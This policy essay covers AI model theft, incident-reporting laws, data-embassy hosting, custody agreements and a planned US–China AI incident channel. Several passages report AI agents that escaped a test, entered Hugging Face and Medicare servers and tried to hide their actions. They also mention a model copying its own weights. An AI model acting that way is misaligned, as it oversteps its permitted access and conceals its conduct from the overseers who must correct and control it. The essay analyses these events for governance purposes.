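A covert transfer could also make conflict less likely. If a state fears that a rival is about to gain an unbeatable lead, stealing the rival's model reduces that lead and the feared loss L, so the state has less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If that is right, perfect security at the leading laboratories could be destabilising. Ted Hall, a young physicist who gave atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, later defended himself on similar grounds, saying he had feared an American monopoly.

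Theft can also show a state what its rival has. Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in April that outsiders could not test Anthropic's Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. A government that knows a system's limits may be less afraid of it. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed otherwise, and in September 1961 US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. This removed one reason for panic in Washington, but it also exposed Soviet weakness, which some historians count among Khrushchev's motives for placing missiles in Cuba a year later.

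A closer race can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an AI arms race mathematically and finds that competitors may take greater risks with safety when they know more about each other's progress. A team that knows its rival is just behind has a strong motive to cut corners on safety. A stolen model may reassure the thief only briefly, because the source host will keep improving its own.

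The stabilising effect is also one-sided as long as the transfer stays secret. The thief knows the gap has narrowed, while the source host plans as if it still had the lead. When the source host discovers the theft, it learns all at once that its advantage has gone, its security has failed and its rival has deceived it. If the rival had caught up openly, the source host could have adjusted its plans over months or years.

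## Reporting duties, hosting agreements and crisis channels

A government that hears of an intrusion from the company responsible has less reason to suspect an attack than one that finds unexplained commands on its own servers. Reporting laws are meant to get that information to governments early. Hosting agreements settle in advance who controls a system in another country, and crisis channels let governments talk once something has gone wrong.

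### Australia's plan

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government announced that it would legislate safety duties for developers of frontier AI, in response to the Medicare breach. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six: to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks, and adapt to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties".

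The government also wants to require developers to notify the affected organisation directly, as well as the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security and signals intelligence agency, according to an ABC News report relayed in a digest by the think tank ASPI (2026). The second notice would help if the first went astray, as OpenAI's email about Medicare nearly did. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that the government has not set a deadline for telling affected parties, and that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. Agencies will also get clearer instructions, because Services Australia took four days in September to investigate the breach and report it to the directorate.

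A government review of the breach suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anyone at the company meant to enter the server. Proving that intent is the main obstacle under existing hacking law.

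None of this was law by mid-November. Mayger (2026) reported in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government had earlier hoped to introduce a bill before the end of the year, but was still writing the legislation when it made the announcement. In *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, ČT24, citing Reuters, expected the bill to reach parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

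### Reporting duties in the European Union and the United States

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets the deadline at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The five-day category expressly includes the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights.

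California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not normally have to report that a foreign spy had stolen its best model. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

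| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline after discovery | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developer tells the AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Developer tells the state | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Developer tells the state | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
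| EU's NIS2 directive on network security | Affected organisation tells a national authority | 24 hours for a first warning | For the most important organisations, typically €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| Australian plan | Developer tells the government and the affected organisation | Not fixed | Not fixed |

Only the Australian plan would require the developer to notify the organisation whose computers its agent had entered. NIS2 instead requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organisations to report intrusions into their own systems, but the 24-hour deadline for reporting starts only when they become aware of an intrusion.

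Existing laws would have done little to help with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI knew about for a month before the Australian government did. The breach would probably not have been reportable in California, because it killed or injured nobody and fell far short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The European code's deadline would have passed around 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email, but it is doubtful that the breach was serious enough to count or that the code covers an internal test that affected only a server outside the EU. Even a prompt report under the code would have gone to Brussels, not to the Australian government.

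A duty to tell the host within 72 hours of discovering the breach would have moved the notification up to about 15 August. That is still eight weeks after the breach, because OpenAI took so long to find it. A deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten that delay, and it may discourage a company from looking. An effective law would therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents and search old records after an incident.

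Hugging Face, the host, knew about the agents before OpenAI did, but it did not know whose they were. A single agency receiving reports from both companies would have been more useful in this case than a reporting deadline, because it could have connected Hugging Face's report on 16 July with OpenAI's internal alert three days later.

The laws also exclude many of the systems that most worry governments. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require anyone to report the loss of a military targeting model to the AI Office.

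### Getting companies to report

A company that has found an incident nobody else knows about can save itself trouble by keeping quiet. Let R be the cost of reporting, such as legal fees and lost customers, q the chance that the incident will come out anyway, and F the fine for hiding it. If the company considers only these costs, it will report when

qF > R

If the cost were $2 million and the chance of exposure were 5%, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. These figures are illustrative, though a low chance of exposure would be consistent with the Medicare breach. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would be too low in this example even if exposure were certain. The European maximum would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion.

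A government can also lower R. Since the 1970s, American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules within ten days to NASA's confidential reporting system have normally escaped a penalty, unless the breach involved an accident or a crime. The Australian review recommends exploring similar protections for reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. Piper Alderman notes that the November announcement did not deal with limits on how the government may use what companies disclose. Without such limits, a company's lawyers may advise it to say as little as possible. If the protection is too broad, however, a company could report a serious failure of its own making and expect to avoid any penalty.

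Developers already share some information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help another developer stop the same kind of escape. However, the agreement is between AI companies and gives a hospital or a ministry no right to be told anything.

### Data embassies

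Estonia keeps copies of essential state databases in a data centre in Luxembourg so that the Estonian state can keep functioning if an attacker disables its computers or occupies the country. Under an agreement the two governments signed in 2017, Luxembourg must protect the Estonian part of the centre, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Luxembourg's courts and police may not search or seize anything there. The site is called a data embassy, although no diplomats work there and its immunity comes from this agreement rather than the general treaty on embassies.

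A state could use the same arrangement to run an AI model abroad. If the host state had promised in a treaty not to touch the servers, secretly copying the weights would be a clear breach, and the owner could take countermeasures without having to settle the argument over sovereignty.

Immunity prevents the host from checking what the guest state runs on its protected servers. The guest could use them to store a stolen model or to launch agents against a third country. In an attack, the host would look like the source and could face claims that it failed to exercise due diligence. An agreement on AI systems therefore needs an exception to immunity that Estonia's databases hardly required, such as a joint inspection within hours of a credible complaint, or a right for the host to cut the network connection without touching the machines.

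### Hosting in the Gulf

Gulf states offer foreign customers similar protections to attract data centres. A 2018 decree in Bahrain allows data that foreign customers keep in the country's data centres to remain subject to the law of their own states. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law with three types of centre. In a "private hub", a foreign government would have its own data embassy. In an "extended hub", an operator could run services under a foreign state's law, by agreement between the two governments. In a "virtual hub", a local provider would host customers' data under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi courts would assist that state's courts.

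The United States has relied more on controlling chips. In May 2025 it and the United Arab Emirates agreed that the Emirati company G42 would build a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. If either company breaks these conditions, Washington can refuse the next shipment. Refusing a shipment is quicker than suing, but it gives Washington no control over a model that someone has already copied.

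American rules also increasingly cover the customers of data centres that rent out computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department took steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those in such centres overseas (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). An operator subject to these limits has more reason to identify its customers, and so a better chance of noticing that it has become a transit host.

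### What a custody agreement should settle

Data embassy agreements protect premises and stored data. An agreement on an AI system also has to divide the five powers of custody over the model. Its main clauses could look like this:

| Clause | What the parties should agree | If a party breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The building and machines that hold the weights, including backups; no further copies without written consent | The owner may withdraw the keys |
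| Keys | Who can decrypt the weights, whether one party is enough, and when the keys expire | The system stops when the keys expire |
| Inspection | Which logs and tests each party may see; how the host can check that the model is the declared one | The host may disconnect the system until the inspection takes place |
| Updates | Notice before a new version, time to test it, and the right to keep the old one meanwhile | The host may refuse the update |
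| Shutdown | Named officials on both sides who can order it at any hour, and a maximum response time | The other party may cut power or network access |
| Seizure | Immunity from local courts and police; what happens in a war or a coup | A breach of treaty, if the states themselves have signed |
| Return or deletion | Destruction of keys and files on a fixed date, with evidence from both sides | Compensation, and no further versions |

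The shutdown clause must also deal with governments that are not parties to the contract. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) cites the US directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as evidence that a single state can suddenly change who has access to a model. A company that promises a foreign ministry 90 days' notice before withdrawing a model cannot keep that promise if its own government orders it to cut off access immediately. For an important system, the supplier's home state would have to sign the contract too.

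Deletion is the hardest clause of a hosting agreement to enforce, because the host cannot prove that it kept no copy. Hardware that never reveals the weights to the host gives better protection than any promise to delete them when the agreement ends.

### The US–China channel

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met at a summit in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese State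 Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Beijing said only that it "attaches importance" to the American position and respects the wording, as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. The two governments differ more substantially on the dialogue's scope. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

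On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described the channel as a direct way for each country to alert the other to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

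It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On 24 November, Abiri's commentary in the Chinese outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), already proposed that the talks move on to what developers must do before they release a system. There appear to be no public reports that the meeting was held or postponed. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen that month, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement.

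### What would trigger an alert

A government can warn another about an AI incident only if it knows the incident has happened. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. The United States has not adopted such rules. According to ASPI, Trump rejected new federal rules in September in favour of a voluntary accord with leading companies. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but this rule, like NIS2, mainly concerns the organisation whose network is affected.

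Experts disagree about the threshold. Triolo considers an agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the other country a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would include an intrusion like the one at Medicare, but the channel might then carry many minor alerts, given how many organisations OpenAI has had to notify. Chan's would reserve the channel for emergencies, but a quiet intrusion into a ministry might go unreported there, even though it could easily look like espionage.

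A severity scale could help. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, propose warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 4 involves widespread incidents in real use, several warning signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have failed and corrective measures do not work. The scale tracks the general state of the danger, so it is awkward for grading a single event. The Hugging Face intrusion, for example, began in a controlled test, as at level 1, but it harmed an outside company and the agents tried to hide their actions, as at level 4. In an alert between governments, the first facts to report would be which systems the agent has reached and whether its developer can still stop it.

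### Hotlines and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. They used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that US aircraft flying towards the area were only going to investigate. The Soviet navy was nearby and could have misread the flights. A similar message might explain that AI agents entering a network had escaped from a test and that their developer was shutting them down.

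A 1971 agreement is a closer model for an AI crisis channel. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. A state that loses control of its own weapons must therefore report such an incident without waiting to be asked.

Crisis channels between Washington and Beijing have a less encouraging record. After a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to answer their calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The telephone lines worked, but the Chinese leadership did not want to talk before it had decided on its position.

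The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 relied more on routine than on emergency calls. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and had sometimes collided. The two navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions, to give advance notice of dangerous exercises, and to meet every year to discuss violations. The agreement gave officers an established way to complain without involving their leaders. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s, though other causes may have contributed. The agreement did not stop Soviet ships from deliberately bumping two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

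The United States and China have had non-binding rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. Their militaries reviewed these rules at a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The meeting is evidence that the two militaries are in regular contact, but it doesn't show that they use the rules in a crisis. China cancelled the same series of talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. The AI dialogue, which grew out of trade talks, could be just as vulnerable to a dispute over tariffs.

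An AI version of the naval agreement could bar agents from nuclear command and early-warning networks, require developers' agents to identify themselves, and have technical staff meet every year. It would be harder to enforce, because naval officers could see and photograph a ship that broke the rules, whereas a state that finds an agent in its network may not know whose it is.

### Operations that states will not report

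A state that steals a model or hides an agent in a rival's network will not announce it, and no reporting duty is likely to change that. A government could also misuse a crisis channel by describing deliberate sabotage as an accident, or by asking for technical details that reveal how the victim detected the intrusion. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

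However, most of the AI intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 were not covert state operations. The developers had not ordered them and eventually admitted them, so earlier notice would not have exposed any government's secrets. The same applies when criminals steal a model or a transit host discovers that strangers have been using its servers. The main danger in these cases is that the victim blames a rival state, which prompt notice with supporting logs can prevent.

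Reporting is harder for a state that deliberately sent an agent and can no longer control it, because a report exposes the operation. The state might give its rival only the information needed to find and stop the agent, directly or through a third country, without admitting where the agent came from. The rival would probably guess the source, but it could contain the damage before deciding how to respond.
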